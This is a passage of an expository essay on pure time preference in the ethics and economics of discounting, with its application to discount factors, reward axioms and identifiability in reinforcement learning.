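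Derek Parfit pointed out that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The arithmetic is right, since the two dates are 499 years apart and 1.05 to the power 499 is about 37 billion. But the result depends heavily on the rate, and nobody in the climate dispute proposed a δ of 5 per cent. Nordhaus's 5 per cent was his rate for consumption.

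| δ per year | Deaths in 500 years that equal one death today | Years until one death today outweighs a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 20,700 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 4,150 |
| 1.5% | 1,710 | 1,390 |
| 5% | 39 billion | 425 |

A lower rate only postpones the problem, because any constant δ above zero eventually makes present welfare count a billion times as much as later welfare. Such weights are acceptable only if δ reflects a real chance that nobody will be alive by then.

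### Saving for people who will be richer

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow objected that giving later welfare equal weight would demand far too much of people living now. Investment turns a small sacrifice today into a larger benefit later, so if the later benefit counts in full, it nearly always seems better to save a bit more. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, describe someone who doesn't care whether they benefit now or later, so keeps investing and would "grow fabulously rich while living in abject poverty".

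A simple model shows how large the sacrifice could be. Suppose all income comes from capital, and capital always earns 5 per cent a year however much of it there is. A society that saves a share s of its income then grows at s times 5 per cent. On the best path, the return must equal the Ramsey discount rate, because otherwise the society could gain by moving a little consumption from one year to another. So the return equals δ + ηg, which makes the growth rate g equal to (return − δ)/η. Dividing growth by the return gives the share to save, for a society with an endless future:

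share saved = (return − δ)/(η × return)

The last column below compares each society with one that saves 20 per cent and grows at 1 per cent a year.

| δ | η | Share saved | Growth per year | Years until people consume more than in the 20% society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% | 95 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 70% | 3.5% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% | 2.45% | 31 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 35% | 1.75% | 28 |

The top row illustrates the objection: people would live on 2 per cent of their income, and for almost a century nobody would be better off than in the 20 per cent society. At δ = 0 and η = 1, the society would save all its income and never consume anything. According to Greaves, Arrow calculated that under plausible conditions a zero rate would require saving more than two thirds of income. In this model, the share of income saved at δ = 0 is 1/η, so a share of two thirds corresponds to η = 1.5.

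Greaves notes that the objection is more compelling here than in the familiar complaint that utilitarianism would have rich people give nearly everything to the poor, because here the sacrifice benefits people who will already be richer than those who make it.

However, the table is a poor argument for a positive δ. If η is 1, raising δ from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent still leaves people saving 70 per cent of their income. Doubling η halves that share at either value of δ. Reducing the share to 25 per cent with η at 1 would require a δ of 3.75 per cent, well above anything Stern or Nordhaus used. Some economists, including Dasgupta, therefore keep δ at zero and conclude that η must be higher than Arrow assumed, which lowers saving without giving welfare less weight because it comes later.

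Anyone who raises η to avoid heavy saving should also favour a great deal of redistribution now, because η also describes how much more an extra pound does for a poor person today than for a rich one. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a reply to Nordhaus in which Stern and a co-author make this point. With η at 3, taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of their resources does good even if more than 99 per cent of the money is lost on the way. By the same calculation, the tolerable loss is 96 per cent at η = 2 and 80 per cent at η = 1.

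The model's assumption about returns matters even more. In practice, the hundredth machine in a factory adds less than the first, and technology raises incomes even when people save little. Suppose technical progress makes incomes grow at a long-run rate g of 2 per cent a year, returns fall as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income is 30 per cent. Capital then has to grow by 2 per cent a year to keep up with incomes, so saving equals 2 per cent of the capital stock. The capital stock equals 0.3 times income, divided by the return, which settles at δ + ηg. The best share of income to save is therefore 0.3 × g/(δ + ηg). With η = 1 and δ = 0.1 per cent, this is 29 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in the earlier model. With δ = 1.5 per cent, it is 17 per cent. Raising η to 2 lowers the two shares to 15 and 11 per cent, and most people would not find any of these four results absurd.

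Another reply accepts the numbers but holds that valuing later welfare equally does not oblige anyone to maximise the total. Greaves cites Cowen and Parfit's 1992 essay, among others, for this point. A person can agree that a stranger's holiday would be just as good as their own and still have no duty to pay for it. On this view, Arrow's complaint is about how much morality can demand, and lowering the value of later welfare is the wrong way to answer it.

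Some economists also argue for discounting on technical grounds, because the undiscounted total of an endless stream may have no finite value. Greaves reports Dasgupta's answer that any positive rate, however small, would solve this. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year would be enough, and it would not affect any decision people actually face.

### What the weighted sum represents

The distinction between value and duty counts against discounting only if the economists' weighted sum is meant to measure value impartially. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers have attributed this commitment to economists, who need not accept it. Mogensen explains that economists kept the mathematical form of Ramsey's theory but not necessarily his utilitarianism. The sum may instead represent what a particular generation has most reason to do,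 given its attachments. A δ above zero would then insult later people no more than a mother's greater concern for her own son insults other children.

Kelleher is right that this removes the quick refutation. Premise 2 is about how much a gain is worth from no particular person's point of view, and a parent can accept it and still save their own child first. But the weights then need some other defence, and a constant δ is an awkward way to express a permission to favour oneself. Suppose the present generation may count its own welfare at five times anyone else's. That permission doesn't determine how to choose between strangers born in 2126 and those born in 2226. At a δ of 1.5 per cent, the earlier strangers count for more than four times as much as the later ones, though the present generation has no personal stake in either.

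Greaves reports that critics would therefore prefer an impartial measure of value, with separate principles for what people may keep for themselves. Kelleher claims only that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances. He ends with an argument that he thinks would, if sound, be decisive against the way economists now use it.

### Stronger duties to people nearer in time

Mogensen tries to supply the missing defence with what he calls *discounting for kinship*. He argues that people are permitted, and perhaps required, to care more about their children than about strangers. They may also favour their grandchildren, though less strongly, and the extra concern fades with each generation. The discount is based on distance in the family tree, and time is a convenient stand-in for that distance.

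Parfit had two objections to basing a standard discount rate on special relationships. One was that these relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they plainly do. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but far fewer would think so if that one person were the driver's own child.

Parfit's other objection is that the rate would have to fall towards zero, because nobody should care less about a remote descendant than about a stranger alive today. For example, a woman might count her child's welfare at three times a stranger's, with the extra weight above a stranger's halving each generation. Her weights would run 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching 1, so her most distant descendants would still count about a third as much as her children. If a generation lasts 25 years, her yearly discount rate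 is about 1.6 per cent between her children and her grandchildren, 1.2 per cent over the next generation, and almost zero after two centuries.

A constant rate of 1.5 per cent starts out much the same, but after 500 years it has reduced the weight by a factor of 1,710. Mogensen points out that to defend such a weight by appeal to kinship, someone would have to value a gain for one of us above the same gain for each of 1,710 living strangers. That would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He accepts that the rate must decline. Declining rates can lead later generations to overturn earlier plans, but he doesn't think this is irrational when different people, with different families, make the later decisions.

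Kinship also gives no reason to favour earlier strangers over later ones. This matters for climate policy, where much of the harm will fall on poor countries. Someone in a rich country might be choosing between cutting emissions to help people in Bangladesh in 2100 and paying for clean water there now, and is usually unrelated to both groups. Mogensen acknowledges that kinship then seems to justify a δ of zero.

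Mogensen's solution is to ask what everyone alive today has reason to do together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person are drowning, and the two mothers can rescue two of them, but only by working together. They should rescue their own two children, although neither mother has any special reason to choose the other's child over the third person. Similarly, Mogensen suggests, the next generation are the children of humanity as a whole, so none of them are strangers to it. The rescue example is convincing because each mother gets something she has reason to want. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to governments, which negotiate over the climate as separate countries and often fail to protect one another's children.

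Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, makes the bolder claim that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, whoever the people are. He calls this *Robust Temporalism*. In his main example, someone locked in a bunker can stop one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Lloyd says that many people he has asked would stop the earlier missile. At any δ above about 0.26 per cent a year, the 5,000 earlier deaths outweigh the 6,000 later ones, so the intuition, if it is reliable, supports only a low rate.

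Survey evidence on public opinion is mixed. Lloyd re-examines a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which opponents of discounting often cite because 64 per cent of its respondents called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years "equally bad". Lloyd argues that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a century to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. And 54 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the first option would save ten fewer people. Frederick himself suspected that the wording of the questions may have suggested discounting to respondents, and that they doubted whether the later lives would be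 saved, a doubt that would account for some of the 1.2 per cent.

Lloyd explains why nearness should matter by appealing to the events that each person could possibly influence. Nobody can affect the past, and no effect travels faster than light. The person in the bunker and the people in the first town can influence almost all the same future events, while the people in the second town will come too late to influence seventy years of them. He thinks this shared range of responsibility creates a bond, somewhat like shared citizenship. This bond would not cover beings who have no duties, so animals would get only the general concern owed to everyone.

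Beard and Kaczmarek, who are sympathetic to discounting, doubt that such a bond exists. If sharing actual responsibilities strengthened duties, a divorced man might have to rescue his ex-wife from a fire before rescuing their daughter, because his ex-wife shares his duty to look after the children. Lloyd avoids this by counting everything people could influence, whether or not they have a duty to influence it. But then it is hard to see why the overlap should matter. Two people who will never meet don't seem to owe each other anything extra just because either could, in principle, affect the weather on Mars.

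Lloyd also rejects a constant discount rate, because it would always make a single life today outweigh a billion lives later than some date. His weights fall to a minimum above zero and stay there, much like those of the woman with the growing family. So even if kinship or nearness in time justifies some discounting, neither Mogensen nor Lloyd defends multiplying by the same factor every year for ever.

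### Help that can only go forwards

Beard and Kaczmarek defend giving later welfare less weight. They argue that time separates people in several ways that matter together: later people will probably be better off, relationships weaken over time, later people may never exist, and earlier people can help later people but not the reverse. Most of these are familiar reasons to discount for growth, kinship or risk, and Beard and Kaczmarek concede that each one alone might be a reason to discount for something other than time.

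Their treatment of equality shows why it helps to keep the reasons for discounting separate. They would include fairness between richer and poorer generations in δ. But if climate damage left people in 2100 poorer than people today, fairness would favour the later group, and a δ that still counted their welfare for less would do the opposite. A weight that depends on how well off people are avoids this problem.

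Beard and Kaczmarek's most original point is that people can help those who live later but not those who lived earlier. They imagine a mining accident in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from shaft A to shaft B. An uninjured miner in A can help one person in either shaft. Anyone trapped in B could also get help from the uninjured miners already there, while those trapped in A depend entirely on the people in A. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the miner should be more concerned about shaft A, even though every life has the same value. Similarly, only people alive now can help people alive now, while future people can also help each other.

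This seems right when later people could deal with the problem themselves. A government deciding whether to repaint a bridge for the people of 2080 can reasonably leave it to them. But some harms can only be prevented early. People in 2080 cannot bring back a species that died out in 2030. Similarly, if the uninjured miners in shaft B had no tools, the reason for favouring shaft A would disappear. The argument depends on how likely somebody else is to help and how well they could do it. An analyst can estimate both for each project, and they do not fall at a steady annual rate.

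They also consider the view that only people who already exist matter. Someone who held it would discount by the chance of dying, about 0.8 per cent a year in 2021, and would give no weight to anyone born later. This is a view about which people count, and expressing it as a yearly rate makes it look less extreme than it is.

### Respect for what people actually prefer

Descriptivists such as Nordhaus would set the discount rate from observed behaviour. The moral argument for doing so appeals to democracy. People discount their own future welfare, and a government should act on its citizens' preferences, so it should discount future welfare too.

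This argument relies on preferences about the wrong thing. A government needs to know how people would make trades between generations, and borrowing, saving and the interest rates that result from them are weak evidence of that. Lloyd cites two studies that compared private and public attitudes directly. In Jacobs and Matthews's study, people who were more impatient about their own lives were, if anything, less inclined to discount in public policy. In Bechtel and colleagues' study, personal impatience was not correlated with support for four policies aimed at the future. Lloyd says more research is needed to find out how robust these results are.

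Greene (2023), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that preferences between generations are better understood as a bias towards some people over others than as a bias towards earlier times. A grandmother who cares more about 2050 than 2150, for example, may be thinking of people she knows. If so, her preference would not support discounting the welfare of strangers.

Another question is whether to respect a preference that rests on a mistake. Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyment came merely from "weakness of the imagination", and the economist Arthur Pigou blamed a faulty "telescopic faculty". Psychologists have since found some support for this in research that Lloyd summarises. People often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same experience now, and they tend to picture their future selves more as they would picture somebody else. A person who underestimates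 how much a toothache will hurt in ten years has made an error, and would presumably want a government to correct it rather than copy it.

Lloyd replies that the bunker example is different, since nobody imagines 5,000 strangers vividly, whenever they live. This is a fair defence of the intuition about strangers, but it doesn't support the democratic argument, which relies on how people borrow and save for themselves. Today's votes and markets also leave out the preferences of people not yet born, who would bear much of the harm from a high discount rate.

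### What the experts say

In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers who had published on discounting for their views on public decisions with a horizon of at least a hundred years. They compared the answers with those economists had given in an identical survey, which Drupp and colleagues published in 2018. Both surveys had separate questions on the social discount rate and each part of the Ramsey rule.

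| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 46 | 627 |
| Replied | 29 (63%) | 197 (31%) |
| Gave any figures | 15 | 185 |
| δ: median | 0% | 0.5% |
| δ: mean | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Answered δ = 0 | 64% | 25% |
| η: median | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Social discount rate: median | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Social discount rate: mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Would accept a rate of 2% | all but one | 77% |

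Zero was the most common answer for δ in both groups, but most of the economists gave a higher number. Broome guessed in 1994 that more economists disapproved of discounting well-being than approved of it. We can't tell from the survey whether he was right, because many of the positive answers weren't about pure time preference. In the written comments, both groups' most frequent reason for a δ above zero was the risk that future society won't exist. Someone who answered 0.1 per cent for that reason agrees with Stern and everyone else who thinks later welfare counts equally if it arrives.

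The philosophers' percentages also come from very few people. Only 15 of the 29 gave any figures, and some questions got just ten answers, so the 64 per cent represents at most ten philosophers. A few high answers raise their mean to 0.9 per cent, but the median is zero. One philosopher commented that the field understands social discounting poorly and that the survey would not produce meaningful results. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng surveyed professional economists more recently in *The discounting premium puzzle* (2023).

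The two groups end up with similar discount rates because the philosophers' higher η offsets their lower δ. Nesje and colleagues ran a standard climate model with the median view of each group, among those who gave both δ and η. The philosophers' median view was a δ of 0.075 per cent and an η of 1.25, and the economists' was 0.5 per cent and 1. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2.6 per cent for the philosophers and 2.5 per cent for the economists. In the model, both sets of values lead to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century, and to a cost of slightly more than $200 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

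This agreement would not extend to health benefits, because the growth component drops out and the disagreement about δ remains. A year of life a century from now has a weight of 0.93 with the philosophers' δ and 0.61 with the economists'. A health ministry therefore has more reason than a transport ministry to settle whether later welfare should count for less.

### When the reward measures welfare

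The moral arguments are relevant to choosing γ only if the reward measures how well people's lives go at different dates, so they do not apply to the bus engine. Even when the reward does measure this, it matters whether the early and late rewards belong to the same person.

Philosophers have criticised pure time preference in both individuals and societies, but for different reasons. According to a passage quoted on HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, an individual with pure time preference is irrational because he fails to see all moments "as equally parts of one life". The passage describes the same preference in a society as unjust, because the living use their position in time to favour themselves.

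A program that manages a woman's savings might earn a reward each year equal to her welfare that year. If she knows what she is doing and wants to enjoy her money early, the designer has a good reason to choose a γ that fits her wishes, perhaps 0.95 a year. Her choice may be unwise, but she is the one who will have less to spend at eighty. If the same program managed a family trust that also provided for her granddaughter, who would need the money fifty years later, a γ of 0.95 would make the granddaughter's welfare then count for about 8 per cent as much as the grandmother's now. The grandmother's impatience about her own life does not justify this. Whether to favour herself over her granddaughter is a separate decision, which she could make openly by setting a share for each of them.

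Discounting later welfare gives unequal weight even to people who are alive now. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on an academic blog, points out that people of different generations are alive at the same time. It calculates that, with a δ of 3 per cent and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. If a man of seventy needs an operation now and a girl of ten will need the same one at seventy, hers counts for about a sixth as much as his at 3 per cent because it is sixty years away, although she is already alive and will be no less ill.

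A designer can produce the same effect by accident. Suppose an agent distributes a small stock of medicine for a clinic. The reward is the improvement in patients' health, each step is a day, and the designer set γ to 0.99 to make training more stable. A dose given today does 1 unit of good, and a dose kept for sixty days would do 1.5 units for a sicker patient. At γ = 0.99, the later benefit counts for only 0.82 units, so the agent gives the dose now. If γ were above about 0.9933, the agent would keep the dose for the sicker patient.

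Patients in two months' time lose the medicine even though the designer never decided that they matter less. If the designer accepts the case for equal weight, the objective should be the undiscounted sum of patients' improvements over the period the stock has to cover. Any chance that doses will spoil should be included in the transition probabilities, so that the agent can respond to it.

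## Check whether a reward and one discount factor can express the judgement

Adding up the good that each dose of a medicine does assumes that no dose's contribution depends on the others. In many ordinary judgements, the contributions do depend on each other. Suppose a nursery has one treat to give out each day and two children, Ann and Ben. If Ann had Monday's treat, Ben should have Tuesday's, and if Ben had Monday's, Ann should have Tuesday's. A reward that depends only on who gets Tuesday's treat must favour the same child whatever happened on Monday, or favour neither. It therefore can't express the nursery's rule with any discount factor.

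Economists and computer scientists have identified conditions, called axioms, that a person's preferences must satisfy for a discounted sum to represent them. A designer can check whether the judgement the agent is supposed to follow satisfies each axiom.

### Ranking streams that are certain

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, imagined a planner who ranks endless streams of consumption, and asked what that ranking would have to be like to imply impatience. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a tidier version of his axioms. The planner must be able to rank any two streams without going round in circles. The main conditions beyond that are:

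- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a stream better or worse.
- Trade-off independence: the exchange the planner would make between today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes later. Someone who hates eating the same dish two days running breaks this condition, because Wednesday's menu affects whether they want curry on Monday or on Tuesday.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, the planner can drop that period and move everything else forward by one without changing the ranking.
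- Continuity: a strict preference survives a small enough change to the streams.

Stationarity makes the discount factor constant over time. Suppose the planner would just accept losing 10 units of welfare in period 1 to gain 11 in period 2. If the same extra period is added to the start of both streams, the exchange moves to periods 2 and 3, and stationarity requires that the planner still just accept it. The ratio 10/11 therefore applies to every pair of neighbouring periods, and the weights run 1, 0.909, 0.826 and so on. Trade-off independence stops the ratio from depending on what people consume. Time consistency is the separate requirement that the planner still agree to the exchange when period 2 arrives.

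The conditions so far allow a discount factor γ of 1 or more, such as 11/10, but continuity rules that out. Suppose one stream has no gains or losses, and another has a loss of 1 now and a gain of ε in every later period. If ε is zero, the second stream is worse, because the first period counts. By continuity, it must still be worse when ε is positive but small enough. But if γ is 1 or more, the first N gains are worth at least Nε, which exceeds the loss once N is greater than 1/ε. The gains therefore outweigh the loss however small ε is, so γ must be below 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, the gains add up to 99ε, and the loss outweighs them whenever ε is below about 0.0101.

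None of these axioms directly requires earlier welfare to count for more, but together they imply it. The result still depends on moral assumptions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* attributes it mainly to sensitivity, which it calls partly an "ethical" condition because it stops the planner from ignoring the loss of one generation among infinitely many. Continuity is also partly a moral assumption. Koopmans measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap at any date, so a change of a millionth of a unit at every date counts as tiny, even if it lasts forever. Someone who thinks that a tiny gain for endlessly many people is an enormous gain will reject this axiom, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. The proof also doesn't apply to a stream with a fixed last period, because N then has a limit.

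Koopmans never specified which streams his planner had to rank, and his axioms turned out to work only if utility is bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues fix this partly by requiring that a sufficiently distant future makes little difference to preferences. Welfare can then grow for ever, as long as discounting outpaces the growth. If welfare grows by 2 per cent per period, the discount factor γ must be below 1/1.02, or about 0.980.

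### Adding chance and choice

Koopmans's planner receives the chosen stream for certain, but an agent usually has to choose actions with uncertain results. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to uncertain streams. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this kind of argument to agents that act. His agent ranks *prospects*, each a starting state and a policy to follow from it. He proposes seven axioms for a rational ranking.

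| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A |
| Negative transitivity | If A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse |
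| Irrelevance of unrealisable actions | Two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there |
| Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks plans for later in the same order before and after it commits to an action |
| Horizon continuity | Following a policy for n steps and then switching approaches the value of never switching as n grows |

The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. They let us give every prospect a number, its utility, so that a gamble's utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results.

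Dynamic consistency then produces the discount factor. Take one state and one action. Before committing to the action, the agent has a utility scale for the plans it might follow afterwards, and after committing it has another. Both scales rank every gamble over those plans in the same order. Two expected-utility scales that agree in this way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. This gives:

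U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and Π is the policy the agent follows from s′. The shift in zero point, R, serves as the reward. The change of unit, Γ, serves as the discount factor, and the axioms don't require it to be the same for every state and action.

A designer often needs a discount factor that varies in this way, for example when a safety measure changes the chance that the stream ends, or when some actions take longer than others.

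### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis gives an example of reasonable preferences that no single γ can represent. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Jumping from the middle path to the low one immediately is worth 80, and starting on the high path and jumping down twice in a row is worth 70. If the agent waits one step before the first jump, these values fall to 70 and 60 respectively.

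Now suppose γ is 0.9. Waiting one step on the middle path is worth 70 in total and leaves the agent in a position worth 80, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An agent that stays on the middle path forever gets −2 at every step, for a discounted return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, the reward for waiting must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever gives −30.

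| Path followed for ever | Intended value | Value at fixed γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 100 |
| Middle | 0 | −20 |
| High | 50 | −30 |

The model gives the wrong values for the middle and high paths and reverses their order. Changing γ wouldn't correct the order. One step of delay lowers the value of either path by 10, so with a single γ, endless delay lowers both by 10/(1 − γ). Subtracting this from 80 for the middle path and 70 for the high path always leaves the middle path 10 ahead.

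The intended values need a different factor on each path. On the high path, one, two and three steps of delay reduce the value from 70 to 60, 55 and 52.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 50, so the factor is 0.5. On the middle path, the same delays reduce the value towards 0, from 80 to 70, 61.25 and 53.6, so the factor is 0.875. With these two factors, Pitis's formula gives every value in the example correctly.

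A fixed γ can still produce the right best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis defines what he calls the *optimizing MDP* by setting the reward for each action as follows:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × E[U\*(s′)]

U\* is the utility when the agent behaves optimally from then on. An agent with these rewards has the correct best policy and correctly values that policy and any single departure from it. But it can misjudge longer departures, as it does with the middle and high paths.

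This matters if the best policy becomes unavailable. Suppose a rockfall closes the low path, and the agent plans again with its old rewards for γ = 0.9. It is on the high path and should stay there, since staying is worth 50 and the middle path is worth 0. But the agent calculates that staying is worth −30, while jumping down and then staying on the middle path is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so it jumps and can't get back.

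Pitis also shows that, with a finite number of states, an agent's true loss shrinks to zero as its policy approaches the best one in the optimizing MDP. This offers some reassurance about nearly optimal agents, but the MDP can still rank two poor policies in the wrong order. The formula is also less useful for design than it looks, because it requires the optimal utilities, and a designer who knew those could already tell the agent what to do.

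### Factors above 1

The axioms allow the discount factor to exceed 1 for some actions. In Pitis's example, an agent tries to stay on the high path, but half the time it trips and slides to the middle path, from which it jumps down. The reward for trying is 25, the discount factor is 1.2, and the value from the middle path is 80. The value X of this policy therefore satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. X is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, which reduces the effective factor on X to 0.6.

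Richard Meyer, and later Epstein, concluded that the factor can never be more than 1, because repeating the same step before a fixed future would then make the value grow without limit. Pitis answers that a rational agent needn't have a value for a sequence that can't happen, such as the same opening move in chess repeated forever. This seems right, but a designer who uses a factor above 1 then has to check that the environment prevents such repetition.

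### The condition behind the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. It considers preferences over *histories*, which are finite records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories.

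The usual expected utility axioms imply that each history has a utility. The designer can then set the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a condition called *temporal γ-indifference*.

Suppose history A has a utility of 10 and history B has a utility of 4, and the same step t could come before either. Under the condition, putting t first must multiply the difference of 6 by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is 0.5, the difference becomes 3. The factor may depend on t, but it must be the same for every pair of histories that could follow t.

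A person can check this without assigning numbers to utility. At γ(t) = 1, the condition means that two coin flips are equally good. One gives "t, then A" on heads and B on tails, and the other gives "t, then B" on heads and A on tails. Both give A half the time, B half the time and t half the time. They differ only in which history, A or B, comes after t.

The discounted sum follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The difference between "t, then A" and t alone must be γ(t) times the utility of A, so:

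u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The reward for the step is u(t). Applying the formula again to the steps in A gives the whole discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so the condition is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. To use a single γ, γ(t) must also be the same for every step.

This result doesn't support impatience, because a factor of 1 at every step satisfies the condition. Koopmans's argument about endless tiny gains doesn't apply, since every history is finite. By this standard, someone who counts later reward in full is as rational as someone who discounts it.

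### When the condition fails

The nursery's rule fails the condition because giving Ann the treat on Monday makes Ben the better choice on Tuesday, and giving it to Ben on Monday makes Ann the better choice. Multiplying a difference by a factor of 0 or more can't reverse its sign. The designer can fix this by including Monday's recipient in the state. Similarly, a state that includes how well life was going before can accommodate the view that an improving life is better than a worsening one.

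Attitudes to risk can also make the past matter. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that gets 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose its score is the mean of its total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0, so the score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward, so the state has to include it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly adds a "stock" to the state, and restates the extra condition as a property of the utility function.

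Adding memory doesn't always help. Suppose a factory may cause at most 1 unit of expected harm. Plan A earns 10 and causes 2 units, while plan B earns 5 and causes 1, so the owner has to prefer B. If each plan instead has a one-half chance of a shutdown, with no earnings and no harm, the gamble on A has expected earnings of 5 and expected harm of 1, and the gamble on B has 2.5 and 0.5. Both gambles are within the limit, so the owner prefers the one on A. This reversal breaks the independence axiom, so no single reward can represent the owner's preferences over gambles.

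If a taxi company puts safety before everything else, its preferences violate continuity instead. No gain in punctuality can compensate for any increase in the chance of a crash, so no weighting can combine the two into one reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need two rewards in order of priority, with the second used only to break ties in the first. It shows that the best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies under a limit such as the factory's.

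*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The usual axiom implies that tossing a coin between two actions can never be better than both of them, which rules out the bonus that some learning methods give an agent for varying its actions at random. The narrower axiom allows this bonus, and the paper keeps Pitis's discount factor, which depends on state and action.

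Other recent work accepts the theorem and examines what it leaves out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that organisms' goals, which evolved because they aid survival and reproduction, differ in kind from those the hypothesis aims to describe. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the search for further axioms about goals as an open problem.

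### The same choices with different patience

Even if a reward and a discount factor represent someone's preferences, an observer may be unable to infer that reward and discount factor from the person's choices. Rawat describes *identification* as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. The table uses the bus engine example to show how badly identification can fail. Each column represents a different manager, and the rewards for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0 come from Pitis's formula for the optimizing MDP.

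| Reward for | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a low-mileage engine | 1 | 2.93 | 5.34 |
| Keeping a high-mileage engine | 0.2 | 1.92 | 4.08 |
| Replacing the engine | −0.5 | 1.64 | 4.31 |

All three managers keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. They also agree on the total value of each action, so they would behave identically even if they sometimes made mistakes, and made fewer when more was at stake. Yet one is patient and another, with γ = 0, gives no weight to the next period. The γ = 0 manager's reward for a replacement already includes all the later benefits of a new engine.

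The two managers choose differently at high mileage if the company announces that it will scrap the bus after this period. The patient manager now keeps the old engine, since 0.2 is better than −0.5. The γ = 0 manager still replaces it, since 4.31 is better than 4.08, and pays for a new engine that nobody will use. An observer who had guessed the wrong pair of reward and discount factor would have predicted every past choice correctly but mispredicted this one.

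*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, faces this ambiguity. Pitis notes that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 theorem gives a set of rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal. His own construction gives a unique reward, but only for a chosen γ and only if the observer knows the preferences completely.

Economists have the same problem with *dynamic discrete choice* models, which estimate preferences from repeated decisions between a few options. John Rust's study of engine replacement at a bus company is the best-known example. Rust, and later Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, showed that you can't infer the discount factor from choices if the rewards can take any values. Many economists therefore fix γ in advance in applied studies. Others look for something that changes later rewards but not present ones, like the announcement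 about the bus, because a response to it is evidence of patience.

The ambiguity matters for a program that manages someone's savings. A woman who spends heavily at sixty may be impatient, or she may expect to enjoy travel less at eighty. A new treatment that would keep her active at eighty gives her a strong reason to save more if she had expected to enjoy travel less, but a weaker one if she is impatient. Her past spending doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be better for the program to ask her.

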